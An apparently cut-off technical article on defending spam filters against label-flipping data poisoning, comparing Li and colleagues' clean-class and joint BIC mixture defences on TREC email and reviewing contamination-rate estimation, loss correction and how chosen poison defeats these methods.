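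*A BIC-based Mixture Model Defense against Data Poisoning Attacks on Classifiers* argues that the 2020 method may fail even when only one class is poisoned, because a defender who doesn't know which one it is may use the poisoned class as the reference for cleaning the other. When both classes are poisoned, neither is a safe reference.

### The TREC 2005 experiment

Li and colleagues (2024) tested the clean-class defence under these conditions. They used the TREC collection, which contains about 39,000 ham and 53,000 spam emails, labelled according to the relationship between sender and receiver. They reduced each email to word counts after removing very common and very rare words and stemming the rest, which left a vocabulary of about 30,000 words. Their three classifiers included a linear SVM and a bidirectional LSTM with 128 hidden units.

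Six of the 12 attacks placed between 1,000 and 6,000 ham emails in the spam set, and the other six poisoned both sets. The poison came from emails left over from the training and test sets.

The clean-class defence requires the defender to know which class is clean, but in the experiment the defender couldn't know this. Li and colleagues therefore applied the defence to ham and spam alternately until the total BIC score stopped improving. They always cleaned ham first, using the spam set as the reference.

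The table gives the SVM's accuracy without a defence and with the clean-class defence. The detection rate is the share of poisoned emails the defence found, and the false-removal rate is the share of clean emails it flagged.

| Attack (h, s) | SVM accuracy, no defence | SVM accuracy, clean-class defence | Detection rate | False-removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 95.2% | 95.8% | – | 5.1% |
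| (0, 1000) | 88.7% | 94.3% | 88.5% | 7.2% |
| (0, 2000) | 84.6% | 91.2% | 83.4% | 7.8% |
| (0, 3000) | 82.2% | 85.2% | 73.0% | 8.8% |
| (0, 4000) | 79.3% | 68.8% | 36.4% | 32.1% |
| (0, 5000) | 77.3% | 60.4% | 19.5% | 36.2% |
| (0, 6000) | 75.0% | 57.0% | 11.2% | 38.7% |
| (1000, 1000) | 83.4% | 92.2% | 86.3% | 6.0% |
| (1000, 2000) | 79.2% | 90.9% | 84.2% | 6.8% |
| (2000, 1000) | 78.3% | 90.6% | 82.8% | 6.3% |
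| (2000, 2000) | 74.9% | 82.9% | 74.5% | 21.3% |
| (2000, 4000) | 71.4% | 63.9% | 21.0% | 29.6% |
| (4000, 2000) | 71.1% | 71.5% | 43.9% | 27.0% |

The defence worked well against small attacks, even when both classes were poisoned. It recovered most of the lost accuracy at (1000, 1000), but it made the SVM worse at (2000, 4000) and lowered accuracy by 18 points, to 57.0%, at (0, 6000). A filter that gave every email the same label would have scored 50%, since the test set was half ham and half spam.

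The other classifiers followed the same pattern. At (0, 6000), the defence lowered accuracy from 74.9% to 58.0% for logistic regression and from 80.3% to 59.1% for the LSTM. It already reduced the LSTM's accuracy slightly at (0, 3000), from 88.5% to 87.1%, and at (2000, 2000), from 85.2% to 84.0%. Without any defence, the LSTM had withstood those attacks better than the SVM, so cleaning could raise its accuracy less and missing data could lower it more.

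The data themselves were not beyond repair, since the joint mixture defence kept the SVM's accuracy above 87% in all 12 attacks.

### What the defence removed

When the number of ham emails in the spam-labelled set rose from 3,000 to 4,000, the detection rate suddenly fell by half and the false-removal rate rose from 8.8% to 32.1%. The share of poison in that set had risen from 25.3% to 31.2%. Li and colleagues don't explain why the change came at that point.

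If the published rates are accurate, the defence removed about 5,600 clean emails and 1,460 poisoned ones at (0, 4000). At (0, 6000), it removed about 6,760 clean emails and 670 poisoned ones, or about ten clean emails for every poisoned one.

At (0, 4000), the defence slightly reduced the share of poison in the whole training set, from 18.6% to 17.6%, yet the SVM's accuracy fell by more than ten points. A likely explanation is that most of the clean emails it removed were ham. The arithmetic is consistent with this, but it can't be checked directly because the paper gives one false-removal rate for both classes together.

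Before cleaning, 4,000 of the 12,651 genuine ham emails (31.6%) were labelled spam. If all the wrongly removed emails came from the ham set, cleaning left only about 3,040 correctly labelled ham emails and 2,540 mislabelled ones, which raised the mislabelled share to 46%. At (0, 6000), the same calculation takes the share from 41% to 74%. A filter trained on that data would learn to classify most ham as spam, so an accuracy of 57% is about what one would expect.

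This also fits the order in which Li and colleagues cleaned the classes. In all six one-class attacks the ham set was clean, and the defence began by comparing the ham set with a spam set full of ham. The defence alternates between the classes, so it can clean the spam set later, but by then the ham set it uses as a reference may have lost much of its genuine ham. The procedure stops when the BIC score settles, which means that the models have stopped changing but doesn't guarantee that the right emails are left.

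### Two poisoned classes or the wrong reference?

The comparison between attacks of equal size shows that two-class poisoning can't fully explain why a defence built for one class fails in these results.

Without a defence, splitting the poison between both classes harmed the SVM and the LSTM slightly more than putting it all in one class, by an average of 3.3 and 1.9 points respectively, and made no clear difference to logistic regression.

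With the clean-class defence, the order reversed. The SVM was more accurate under the two-class attack in every comparison:

| Total poison | One-class attack | Accuracy with defence | Two-class attacks | Accuracy with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | (0, 2000) | 91.2% | (1000, 1000) | 92.2% |
| 3,000 | (0, 3000) | 85.2% | (1000, 2000); (2000, 1000) | 90.9%; 90.6% |
| 4,000 | (0, 4000) | 68.8% | (2000, 2000) | 82.9% |
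| 6,000 | (0, 6000) | 57.0% | (2000, 4000); (4000, 2000) | 63.9%; 71.5% |

The defence did worst against attacks that put all the poison in the spam set. These attacks left one class clean, as the 2020 method requires, but the method also requires the defender to know which class is clean. Not knowing this, the defender started with the poisoned spam set as the reference. Splitting the same amount of poison between the classes left less of it in the spam set, so the starting reference was cleaner.

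That doesn't make poison in the ham set harmless. Its effect is easier to see if the number of ham emails in the spam set stays at 2,000 while the number of spam emails in the ham set grows:

| Attack (h, s) | SVM accuracy with defence | Detection rate | False-removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2000) | 91.2% | 83.4% | 7.8% |
| (1000, 2000) | 90.9% | 84.2% | 6.8% |
| (2000, 2000) | 82.9% | 74.5% | 21.3% |
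| (4000, 2000) | 71.5% | 43.9% | 27.0% |

Adding the first 1,000 spam emails to the ham set made almost no difference. The next 1,000 lowered accuracy by eight points and tripled the rate of false removals. Adding poison to the second class therefore weakened the defence. However, the total amount of poison also rose, and this comparison can't separate the two effects. The same is true with 4,000 ham emails in the spam set, where adding 2,000 spam emails to the ham set lowered the defended accuracy from 68.8% to 63.9%.

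The experiment thus mixes the problem of not knowing which class to trust with the problem of having no trustworthy class. Separating them would take runs that Li and colleagues did not report. The simplest would be to repeat the six one-class attacks with the defender told that ham is clean, which is how the 2020 method was meant to be used. If accuracy then stayed high at (0, 6000), most of the 18-point loss would come from the wrong reference. Starting with the spam set instead of the ham set would test how much the order matters. So would attacks such as (4000, 0), which poison only ham. Starting with ham would then be the right choice, and the defence should perform much better.

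If the inventory of label sources rules out poison labelled as ham, the defender can keep ham as the reference throughout, and these poor results are weak evidence of how the method would perform. If either class might be poisoned, alternating between them is risky because the result depends on which class is the reference first. Alternating worked here, at least for the SVM, when the spam set contained at most 3,000 poisoned emails and the ham set at most 1,000. But a defender who sees only the mixed labels doesn't know how many poisoned emails each set contains.

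## Estimating and correcting unequal contamination

A defender who can't tell which class is clean might try to estimate how much poison each class contains. Statisticians study this problem as mutual contamination, in which each observed class is a mixture of the two true classes. Their methods allow the two contamination rates to differ but assume the poison is a random sample of the other class, and an attacker can deliberately break that assumption.

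### Two mixtures of the same two classes

Let $S$ be the distribution of genuine spam, meaning the probability of every possible spam email, and let $H$ be the same for genuine ham. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2016), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, write the two observed sets as mixtures:

$$\tilde S = (1-a)S + aH, \qquad \tilde H = (1-b)H + bS$$

Here $\tilde S$ is the spam-labelled set, $\tilde H$ is the ham-labelled set, and $a$ and $b$ are their contamination rates. For attack (2000, 4000), $a = 0.312$ and $b = 0.188$. The defender has samples from $\tilde S$ and $\tilde H$ but doesn't know $a$, $b$, $S$ or $H$.

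Blanchard and colleagues studied contamination that arises without an attacker. They wanted to train a classifier to distinguish neutrons from gamma rays in a radiation detector, but no laboratory can produce a pure sample of either, because fission emits both and background radiation adds more.

Class-conditional label noise is a closely related model in which each genuine example has a fixed chance of getting the wrong label, depending only on its true class. The flip rate in this model is the share of a true class that is mislabeled, while a contamination rate is the share of the examples under a label that are mislabeled. Under attack (2000, 4000), the flip rate is 31.6% for genuine ham and 18.5% (2,000 out of 10,835) for genuine spam.

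These flip rates are close to the contamination rates only because the classes are about the same size. In the PhishTank example, 500 phishing sites labelled "not phishing" would make up 8.6% of that label (the contamination rate) but only 0.3% of all phishing sites (the flip rate). Using one rate in a formula meant for the other could give a result that is wrong by a factor of about 30.

### Why many pairs of rates fit the same data

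Even unlimited data would not determine $a$ and $b$ without further assumptions. After the attack, the ham-typical word from the earlier examples has a probability of 0.83% in the ham-labelled set and 0.38% in the spam-labelled set. All four explanations below produce exactly those two numbers.

| Explanation | $a$ | $b$ | Word in true spam | Word in true ham |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The actual attack | 31.2% | 18.8% | 0.10% | 1.00% |
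| A milder attack | 20% | 10% | 0.25% | 0.90% |
| No attack | 0% | 0% | 0.38% | 0.83% |
| Class names swapped | 68.8% | 81.2% | 1.00% | 0.10% |

Adding more words doesn't help, because the same calculation works for all of them at once. *Decontamination of Mutual Contamination Models* (Katz-Samuels, Blanchard and Scott, 2019) proves that such problems generally have infinitely many solutions. In statistical terms, the contamination rates are not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data would not determine them.

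Blanchard and colleagues impose two conditions that make them identifiable. The first, $a + b < 1$, rules out the swapped explanation but still allows one class to be mostly poison, for example at rates of 70% and 20%. If the sum is exactly 1, the two labelled sets have the same distribution and the labels carry no information. If the sum is above 1, swapping the two class names brings it below 1, as Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019) point out in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*.

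The second condition is mutual irreducibility, which requires that neither the distribution of genuine spam nor that of genuine ham contains a share of the other.

The two classes can be pictured as hills along a line, with ham on the left and spam on the right. If the hills have the same bell shape and width, no copy of the ham hill fits entirely under the spam hill, however much the copy's height is reduced, because far enough to the left the spam hill is always lower than the copy. The same is true in the other direction, so the condition holds.

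The condition fails if the spam hill is wider than the ham hill, because its tails are thick enough on both sides for a small copy of the ham hill to fit underneath. For bell curves, if the spam hill is twice as wide and the centres are two ham standard deviations apart, the largest copy that fits is 26% of the ham hill. At five standard deviations, it is only 0.8%, so well-separated classes may come close enough to meeting the condition.

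For email, irreducibility holds if some kind of ham never occurs in genuine spam and some kind of spam never occurs in genuine ham. Nobody can confirm this from the mixed labels alone. If it fails, the method treats the ham-like part of genuine spam as poison. Blanchard and colleagues prove that, among the explanations that fit the data, their two conditions always select the one with the largest total contamination. So when irreducibility fails, the estimated total is too high, provided the rest of the model is right.

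### Recovering both rates

The method first rewrites each observed set in terms of the other. Solving the second mixture equation for $H$ gives $H = (\tilde H - bS)/(1-b)$. Putting this into the first equation gives

$$\tilde S = (1-u)S + u\tilde H, \qquad u = \frac{a}{1-b}$$

The same steps for the ham-labelled set give

$$\tilde H = (1-v)H + v\tilde S, \qquad v = \frac{b}{1-a}$$

Now each equation contains only one unknown distribution. Finding $u$ or $v$ is called mixture proportion estimation, which means estimating how much of one observed distribution is contained in another. With irreducibility, $u$ is the largest share of $\tilde H$ that the defender can subtract from $\tilde S$ without making the probability of any email negative.

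For attack (2000, 4000), the two proportions are

$$u = \frac{0.312}{0.812} = 0.384, \qquad v = \frac{0.188}{0.688} = 0.273$$

Suppose 5% of genuine ham belongs to a type of email that never occurs in genuine spam. This type makes up 0.812 × 5% = 4.06% of the ham-labelled set and 0.312 × 5% = 1.56% of the spam-labelled set. Dividing the second share by the first gives $u$ = 0.384. An estimator searches for types of email where this ratio is smallest.

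The contamination rates then follow:

$$a = \frac{u(1-v)}{1-uv} = \frac{0.384 \times 0.727}{0.895} = 0.312, \qquad b = \frac{v(1-u)}{1-uv} = \frac{0.273 \times 0.616}{0.895} = 0.188$$

The accuracy of the estimates depends on how distinctive the most distinctive available emails are. If the defender had only the word in the table and an equally distinctive word in spam, the smallest ratios would be 0.458 and 0.374 instead of 0.384 and 0.273. The estimated rates would then be 34.6% and 24.5%, both too high.

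### How accurate are the estimates?

Blanchard and colleagues tested two estimators on data where they knew the contamination rates. The first trains a classifier to separate the two labelled sets, then compares how common the most extreme examples are in each set. It makes this comparison using the classifier's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of positives caught against the share of negatives wrongly flagged. The second uses the highest and lowest probabilities the classifier assigns, after trimming outliers. The tests used artificial waveforms and handwritten 3s and 8s, with 1,000 or 2,000 examples per label.

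| Data | True rates (class 0, class 1) | ROC estimate | Extreme-probability estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waveforms | 10%, 25% | 9.8%, 27.9% | 19.2%, 13.9% |
| Waveforms | 15%, 5% | 14.4%, 5.9% | 3.7%, 8.3% |
| Digits | 10%, 25% | 13.3%, 25.7% | 10.7%, 5.6% |
| Digits | 15%, 5% | 16.3%, 6.0% | 1.9%, 4.8% |

The ROC estimates were off by at most 3.3 percentage points. The second method misidentified the more contaminated class in all four tests, which would be a serious mistake for a defender choosing which class to trust. Other researchers had reported better results with that approach using different classifiers, and Blanchard and colleagues did not resolve the disagreement.

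Extreme probabilities are fragile because one badly estimated example can spoil the result. de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, use a group of examples instead. To estimate how often genuine spam gets the ham label, the defender would:

1. Train a classifier on half of the data to recognise spam-labelled emails.
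2. Rank the other half by score and keep a top group of at least a chosen size, with the cut-off that gives the highest share of spam labels.
3. Count the ham labels in that group. If nearly all its emails are really spam, the share of ham labels is close to the flip rate.

They also prove how far the estimate can be from the truth. For two classes and a selection rule fixed in advance, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

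$$|\hat e - e| \le \frac{2(r+\varepsilon)}{1-e_S-e_H} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{m}}$$

Here $e_S$ and $e_H$ are the flip rates of genuine spam and ham, $e$ is whichever of the two is being estimated, and $m$ is the number of emails in the group. The term $r$ is the smallest share of wrong-class emails that any rule could achieve for a group of the required size, and $\varepsilon$ measures how far the chosen rule falls short of the best one.

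The guarantee is loose at the attack rates (2000, 4000). Each percentage point of $r$ or $\varepsilon$ can add four points of error. With 1,000 emails in the group and 95% confidence, the second term alone is 8.6 points.

Actual errors were smaller. In the tests closest to unequal poisoning, de Juan and colleagues gave each class its own random noise rate between 0% and 50%. On letter recognition with random forests, their two algorithms had mean errors of 0.006 and 0.007, compared with 0.041 for the extreme-probability method. On satellite images, again with random forests, the three methods had nearly equal errors of 0.020 to 0.021.

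These figures look better than they are because they average over every pair of true and observed labels. With 26 letters, a mean error of 0.006 could still mean an average error of up to 0.078 in the rate at which each letter keeps its correct label. All the datasets had more than two classes, and de Juan and colleagues warn that the method may work poorly when one class is much smaller than the other.

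*Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* (Hirose, Narahara and Kanamori, 2026) replaces irreducibility with the assumption that two features are independent within a true class, so knowing one doesn't help predict the other. Mixing the classes normally destroys this independence. The defender can therefore subtract different amounts of one labelled set from the other until the independence returns. For attack (2000, 4000), the right combination for spam is $S = 1.624\tilde S - 0.624\tilde H$.

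They tested a version of the method on artificial data in which one set was half positive and the other one-fifth positive, equivalent to contamination rates of 50% and 20%. With 1,000 examples per set, the average errors were 2.5 and 2.0 percentage points, and with 100 they were 7.7 and 5.6 points. They built the data to satisfy the independence assumption, so the results show how well the method works when that assumption is true.

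Email may fit this assumption less well. If genuine spam comes from several campaigns, words from the same campaign will tend to occur together even in a clean spam set. Hirose and colleagues provide a statistical test that checks the assumption without clean labels. In a simulation with a mild violation, the test detected it 57% of the time with 500 examples per set and 99% with 2,000. The defender would still have to find suitable features among thousands of words, and testing many pairs makes false discoveries likely.

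### How contamination changes measured error

With estimates of $a$ and $b$, the defender can correct error rates measured on held-out emails whose labels are unreliable. Let $f_H$ be the share of genuine ham that a filter marks as spam, and $f_S$ the share of genuine spam that it lets through. Balanced error is the average of $f_H$ and $f_S$, so it weights both classes equally whatever their sizes.

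A filter appears to make a mistake on poison whenever it classifies the email correctly. The apparent error rates are therefore

$$\tilde f_H = (1-b)f_H + b(1-f_S), \qquad \tilde f_S = (1-a)f_S + a(1-f_H)$$

Averaging them and collecting terms gives

$$\text{observed error} = \tfrac12 - (1-a-b)\left(\tfrac12 - \text{true error}\right)$$

Contamination pulls the balanced error towards one half, the error rate of random guessing. In attack (2000, 4000), $1-a-b = 0.5$, so a true error of 0.05 appears as $0.5 - 0.5 \times 0.45 = 0.275$. A filter that is wrong on 5% of each class appears, on the contaminated data, to flag 21.9% of ham and miss 33.1% of spam.

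The formula depends only on the sum of the two rates, so the defender can't use a single balanced error to work out how the poison is divided between the classes, but can still use balanced errors to rank filters correctly. Filters with true errors of 5% and 10% would appear to have errors of 27.5% and 30%. Because the gap is half as wide and the results are noisier, the defender would need about 12 times as many held-back emails to tell the filters apart, assuming each is tested on a separate sample.

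Other performance targets change meaning when the labels are contaminated. Suppose a defender tries to protect legitimate mail by adjusting the filter until it flags no more than 1% of ham-labelled emails. Since 18.8% of those emails are really spam, the filter can catch at most 5.3% of spam (0.01/0.188) without exceeding the limit, which would make it almost useless.

### Why the threshold moves

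Many filters score an email by its likelihood ratio, meaning how probable it is as spam divided by how probable it is as ham. If the true ratio is $r$, the ratio in the contaminated data is

$$\tilde r = \frac{a + (1-a)r}{(1-b) + br}$$

As long as $a + b < 1$, $\tilde r$ rises whenever $r$ rises. Contamination narrows the range of scores but leaves the emails in the same order. The same ideal ranking therefore still maximizes the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random spam email scores higher than a random ham email.

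Contamination usually changes the best threshold, although a threshold of 1 stays at 1 whatever the contamination rates are. If four-fifths of incoming mail is ham and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the filter should flag emails with a true ratio above 4, which corresponds to a ratio of 1.96 in the contaminated data. A defender who kept the threshold at 4 would never flag anything, because the highest possible contaminated ratio is $0.688/0.188 = 3.66$.

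For classifiers that output probabilities, unequal flip rates move the threshold even when new mail has the same class proportions as the training data. Consider an email that is equally likely to be ham or spam. Its chance of carrying the spam label is

$$\tfrac12(1-e_S) + \tfrac12 e_H = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(e_H-e_S)$$

With flip rates of 31.6% for ham and 18.5% for spam, the best threshold is 0.566. It would stay at 0.5 if the flip rates were equal. (Blanchard and colleagues' formula would put the threshold at 0.624, but one step of their proof assumes that every spam-labelled email is equally likely to be poison whatever it contains. That conflicts with their own noise model.)

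The defender can apply such a correction after training. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) describes one for a neural network's output probabilities.

### Correcting the training loss

Another option is to correct the loss, the penalty that training tries to minimise. Natarajan and colleagues proposed the standard version in 2013, and *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) sets out its formula. If $L_{\text{spam}}$ is the penalty when the true label is spam and $L_{\text{ham}}$ the penalty when it is ham, the corrected penalties are

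$$\text{labelled spam: } \frac{(1-e_H)L_{\text{spam}} - e_S L_{\text{ham}}}{1-e_H-e_S}, \qquad \text{labelled ham: } \frac{(1-e_S)L_{\text{ham}} - e_H L_{\text{spam}}}{1-e_H-e_S}$$

For attack (2000, 4000), the corrected losses are $1.37L_{\text{spam}} - 0.37L_{\text{ham}}$ for an email labeled spam and $1.63L_{\text{ham}} - 0.63L_{\text{spam}}$ for one labeled ham. Suppose the uncorrected loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, and the filter correctly classifies a genuine ham email. The corrected loss is −0.63 if the email has the right label, which happens 68.4% of the time, and 1.37 if it has the wrong label, which happens 31.6% of the time. The average is zero, as it would be with clean labels.

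The correction requires the flip rate for each class. A defender who knew only that about a quarter of all labels were wrong might use 25% for both. On average, a mistake on genuine ham would then count as 0.74 instead of 1, and a mistake on genuine spam as 1.26. Training would favour catching spam, so the filter would block more legitimate mail, which is the more harmful error.

Wrong rates sometimes produce impossible results. With these wrong rates, a perfect filter would appear to have an error of −13% on genuine spam. True error cannot be negative, so a clearly negative corrected error means that some assumption is false. A defender can check for negative values in the overall error or in the error on a group of emails whose true class they know. But a plausible value is only weak evidence that the rates are right, because mistakes in the two rates can partly cancel.

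In forward correction, the model predicts the true class, the defender also uses the flip rates to convert this into a prediction of the noisy label, and training compares that prediction with the observed label. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (2026) notes that the method's guarantee requires known or accurately estimated rates.

A neural network can memorise individual false labels even when the defender knows the exact noise rates, as Toner (2023) observed in *Label Noise*. Toner's remedy is to keep the training loss above a floor, which the defender can approximate from the average noise rate. For attack (2000, 4000), even a model that identified every true label would have an average cross-entropy loss of about 0.56 on the noisy labels. A training loss far below that suggests the model has memorised false labels.

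### Losses that don't need the rates

A defender who can't estimate the rates may be able to use a symmetric loss. If $\ell(z)$ is the penalty for a score $z$ in favour of the label, a loss is symmetric when $\ell(z) + \ell(-z)$ is the same for every $z$. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2021), in *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning*, show that the balanced loss then changes in the same way as balanced error:

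$$\text{observed loss} = (1-a-b) \times \text{clean loss} + \text{constant}$$

The constant doesn't depend on the classifier, so the classifier with the lowest observed loss also has the lowest clean loss. The same holds for the AUC version of the loss. The defender needs $a + b < 1$ but doesn't have to know either rate.

With common training losses, the penalties for a score $z$ and its opposite $-z$ don't add up to a constant. For the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-z)$, which SVMs use, they add up to 2 at $z = 0$ but 3 at $z = 2$. In contaminated data this adds a penalty that varies with the model's confidence, and training may produce a different classifier that reduces it. For the sigmoid loss, $1/(1+e^z)$, the two penalties always add up to 1.

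A symmetric loss that is never negative can't be convex (bowl-shaped), so training may stop at a solution that isn't the best one. Even with a symmetric loss, the defender needs to know both contamination rates and the share of spam in future mail to set the threshold that maximises ordinary accuracy.

| Method | What the defender must know | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Loss correction | Both flip rates | Accuracy, for mail with the same class mix as the training data |
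| Threshold correction | Both rates and the class mix of new mail | Accuracy |
| Symmetric loss | Only that $a + b < 1$ | Balanced error or ranking |

### When the attacker chooses the poison

All these results assume that mislabelled ham is a random sample of ham and mislabelled spam a random sample of spam. Blanchard and colleagues say they study random rather than adversarial noise. Li and colleagues picked the poison in their spam experiments at random, which fits the assumption well, but a real attacker can choose the emails deliberately.

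An attacker can easily evade the estimator. Suppose the attacker still adds 4,000 ham emails to the spam set but leaves out one distinctive type of ham, such as replies in long conversations. If genuine spam contains no emails of that type either, the spam-labelled set has none, so the smallest ratio is zero and $u = 0$. The recovery formulas then give $a = 0$ and $b = 0.273$. The defender would conclude that the spam set is clean and the ham set is badly poisoned, when the spam set is actually more heavily poisoned.

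Crafted examples don't fit the model. The emails in Nelson and colleagues' dictionary attack are correctly labelled spam, so a perfect estimate of the share of ham in the spam set would be zero despite the attack. Targeted attacks may also be too small to measure. Yang and colleagues' malware attack used about 0.06% of the training data for each target, while these estimates commonly have errors of one percentage point or more.

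Carefully chosen poison can make a worse filter look better. Suppose invoices make up 10% of genuine ham, and all 4,000 ham emails the attacker adds to the spam set are invoices. The 2,000 spam emails in the ham set are still a random sample. Filter A misclassifies 5% of every kind of email. Filter B is the same except that it marks every invoice as spam.

| | True balanced error | Observed balanced error |
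|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 5.0% | 27.5% |
| Filter B | 9.8% | 16.5% |

Filter B classifies invoices the way the attacker labeled them, so it scores better on the poisoned labels. The balanced-error formula therefore fails, and so does the guarantee for symmetric losses that depends on it. Loss correction with one rate per class similarly fails because invoices are much more likely than other ham to have a false label.

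Label noise that varies between examples is hard to correct even without an attacker. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) found that methods based on estimated noise rates did much worse when the chance of a wrong label depended on the image. Estimation errors also grew sharply once the noise rate passed 50%.

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) extends the algebra of loss correction to flip rates that differ from one example to the next. To use it, the defender would need the correct rates for invoices, newsletters and every other kind of email, which the mixed labels alone can't provide. The proof that the rates can't be identified without assumptions still holds, because giving the attacker more freedom only adds explanations that fit the same data.

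A weaker error correction gives a range rather than a single value, but works against any choice of poison. It needs an upper limit on each contamination rate, which the defender would have to take from the inventory of label sources rather than from the estimators. Suppose a fixed filter flags 21.9% of a large held-back sample of ham-labelled emails, and the defender knows that at most 18.8% of the sample is poison. If the poison reaches that limit and the filter flags all of it, the true false-positive rate is $(0.219-0.188)/0.812 = 3.8\%$, the lowest possible value. If the filter flags none of it, the rate is $0.219/0.812 = 27.0\%$, the highest. The random model gives a single value of 5%, but requires an assumption about how the attacker behaved.

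## Cleaning both classes with one mixture model

The joint mixture defence of Li and colleagues is meant to identify the poisoned emails, which a defender could not do from the two contamination rates alone. The defender models each class as a mixture of several groups, then searches both classes for groups whose emails fit the other class better, without treating either class as a trusted reference.

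When a defender undoes an attack by moving mislabelled ham out of the spam set, Li and colleagues expect the data as a whole to become more probable, because those emails fit the ham model better. They also expect the spam model to become simpler, because it no longer needs a component to describe those emails. BIC combines both effects in one number.

### Fitting the mixtures

For a data set $D$ of $T$ examples and a model with parameters $\theta$,

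$$\text{BIC} = \tfrac12 |\theta| \ln T - L(D;\theta)$$

Here $|\theta|$ is the number of free parameters and $L$ is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the data. A lower BIC is better. We can read the formula as the length of a message that describes the model and then uses it to describe the data. An extra parameter shortens the message only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than $\tfrac12 \ln T$.

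After attack (2000, 4000), the training set has 23,486 emails, so each parameter adds 5.03 points to the penalty. If every component had its own probability for every word, the penalty would leave the defender with far too few components. Li and colleagues therefore used parsimonious mixtures for text, in which components share many of their word probabilities. A component with only 200 probabilities of its own would add about 1,000 points.

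For each class, the defender uses the EM algorithm to fit mixtures of 1 to 25 components and keeps the mixture with the lowest BIC. If that mixture has 25 components, the defender raises the limit and tries again. On the clean TREC emails, this procedure selected 21 components for ham and 18 for spam. After attack (2000, 4000), it selected 40 for ham and 29 for spam.

This assumes the chosen type of component suits the data. The text model treats words as independent within a component, although real emails repeat whole phrases. For images, Li and colleagues used Gaussian (bell-shaped) components whose features vary independently. They suggest trying several types of distribution and keeping the one that fits best, or allowing some correlation between features.

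### Leave, revise or remove

Once the mixtures are in place, the defender assigns each email entirely to the component of its own class that gives it the highest probability. Most components that contain poison also contain clean emails, so deleting every suspicious component would waste good data. The defender instead compares three options for every component in both classes:

1. **Leave it.** Nothing moves, and BIC doesn't change.
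2. **Revise it.** Emails that fit a component of the other class better move there. The defender re-estimates this component from the emails that stay, and also re-estimates each component that received emails. The number of parameters stays the same, so $\Delta\text{BIC} = -\Delta L$.
3. **Remove it.** Every email in the component moves to whichever remaining component fits it best, in either class. The defender re-estimates those components and saves the parameters of the deleted one:

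$$\Delta\text{BIC} = -\tfrac12 |\Lambda| \ln T - \Delta L$$

In these formulas, $\Delta L$ is the log-likelihood after the change minus the log-likelihood before it, and $|\Lambda|$ is the number of parameters in the deleted component.

After these trials, the defender makes only the change that lowers total BIC the most, then tries every component again, because one change can alter the best choice for the others. When no change lowers BIC, the defender drops, rather than relabels, every email whose assigned class differs from its label and trains the classifier on the rest. If no email has changed class, the defender concludes that there was no attack.

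This search may miss the best overall solution. With three options for each of the 69 components found after attack (2000, 4000), there are about $10^{33}$ combinations, far too many to check. The search instead makes the best single change at each step, so BIC never rises, but it can stop when lowering BIC further would require several changes at once.

A deleted component also can't return at a later step, even if it described a genuine kind of email, whereas an email that changed class can change back. Li and colleagues suggest reducing a suspect component's weight instead of deleting it, but leave this to future work.

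### A worked decision

Suppose only two words are informative, "meeting" and "prize", and together they appear ten times in every email. Each component then has one parameter, the share of these words that are "meeting".

| Component | Emails | Share of "meeting" |
|---|---|---|
| Ham | 100 | 90% |
| Spam A | 100 | 15% |
| Spam B | 40 | 80% |

Spam B contains 30 mislabelled ham emails and ten genuine spam emails. The word "meetings" appears nine times in each ham email, mislabelled or genuine, and five times in each of the ten spam emails. With 240 emails, the penalty for each parameter is $\tfrac12 \ln 240 = 2.74$ points.

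Each of the 30 mislabelled emails has a log-likelihood of −3.25 under Ham and −3.62 under Spam B, so revising Spam B moves them all to ham. The ten genuine spam emails stay in Spam B, where the share of "meeting" falls to 50%, which fits them better. Removing Spam B would also move the 30 emails to ham, but it would force the ten genuine spam emails into Spam A, where they fit badly.

| Option for Spam B | Change in log-likelihood | Parameters saved | Change in BIC |
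|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Revise | +33.3 | 0 | −33.3 |
| Remove | +3.8 | 1 | −6.5 |

The defender revises the component and flags the 30 emails. If each component had 11 or more parameters and the changes in fit were the same, removing the component would give the lower BIC. The ten spam emails would then join Spam A and stay in the training set.

### How the method tells which label is wrong

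The defender could also bring the ham together by moving the 100 genuine ham emails into the spam set. In the example, deleting the Ham component and moving its emails to Spam B would raise BIC by 9.1, because Spam B also fits ten spam emails and so fits ham less well.

But suppose Spam B contained only the 30 mislabelled emails. It would then have the same share of "meeting" as the Ham component, and deleting either one would save a parameter without worsening the fit. BIC would be exactly the same whether the defender discarded 30 poisoned emails or 100 genuine ones. The larger group has no advantage in the formula, because Li and colleagues leave out the components' relative sizes. (They report that including them makes little difference to detection.)

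Real data will usually break the tie in the right direction. The 8,651 correctly labelled ham emails in the TREC experiment can support more detailed components than the 4,000 mislabelled ones, so a mislabelled email will tend to match the ham set better than a correctly labelled ham email matches the spam set. This advantage should shrink as the attack grows, and it could reverse if the mislabelled ham outnumbered the correctly labelled ham. The strongest TREC attack used 6,000 mislabelled ham emails, still fewer than the correctly labelled ones.

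A similar limit exists for regression models, which predict a number instead of a class. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) describes a "breaking point" beyond which the data are too poisoned to show what is normal. Clean points can then have larger errors than poisoned ones.

### Results on spam

The joint defence improved all three classifiers in all 12 TREC attacks. The table gives the results for the SVM.

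| Attack (h, s) | SVM accuracy, no defence | SVM accuracy, joint defence | Detection rate | False-removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 95.2% | 96.8% | – | 1.8% |
| (0, 1000) | 88.7% | 96.1% | 89.0% | 2.5% |
| (0, 2000) | 84.6% | 95.3% | 90.4% | 8.4% |
| (0, 3000) | 82.2% | 94.3% | 90.4% | 8.8% |
| (0, 4000) | 79.3% | 94.1% | 86.9% | 5.5% |
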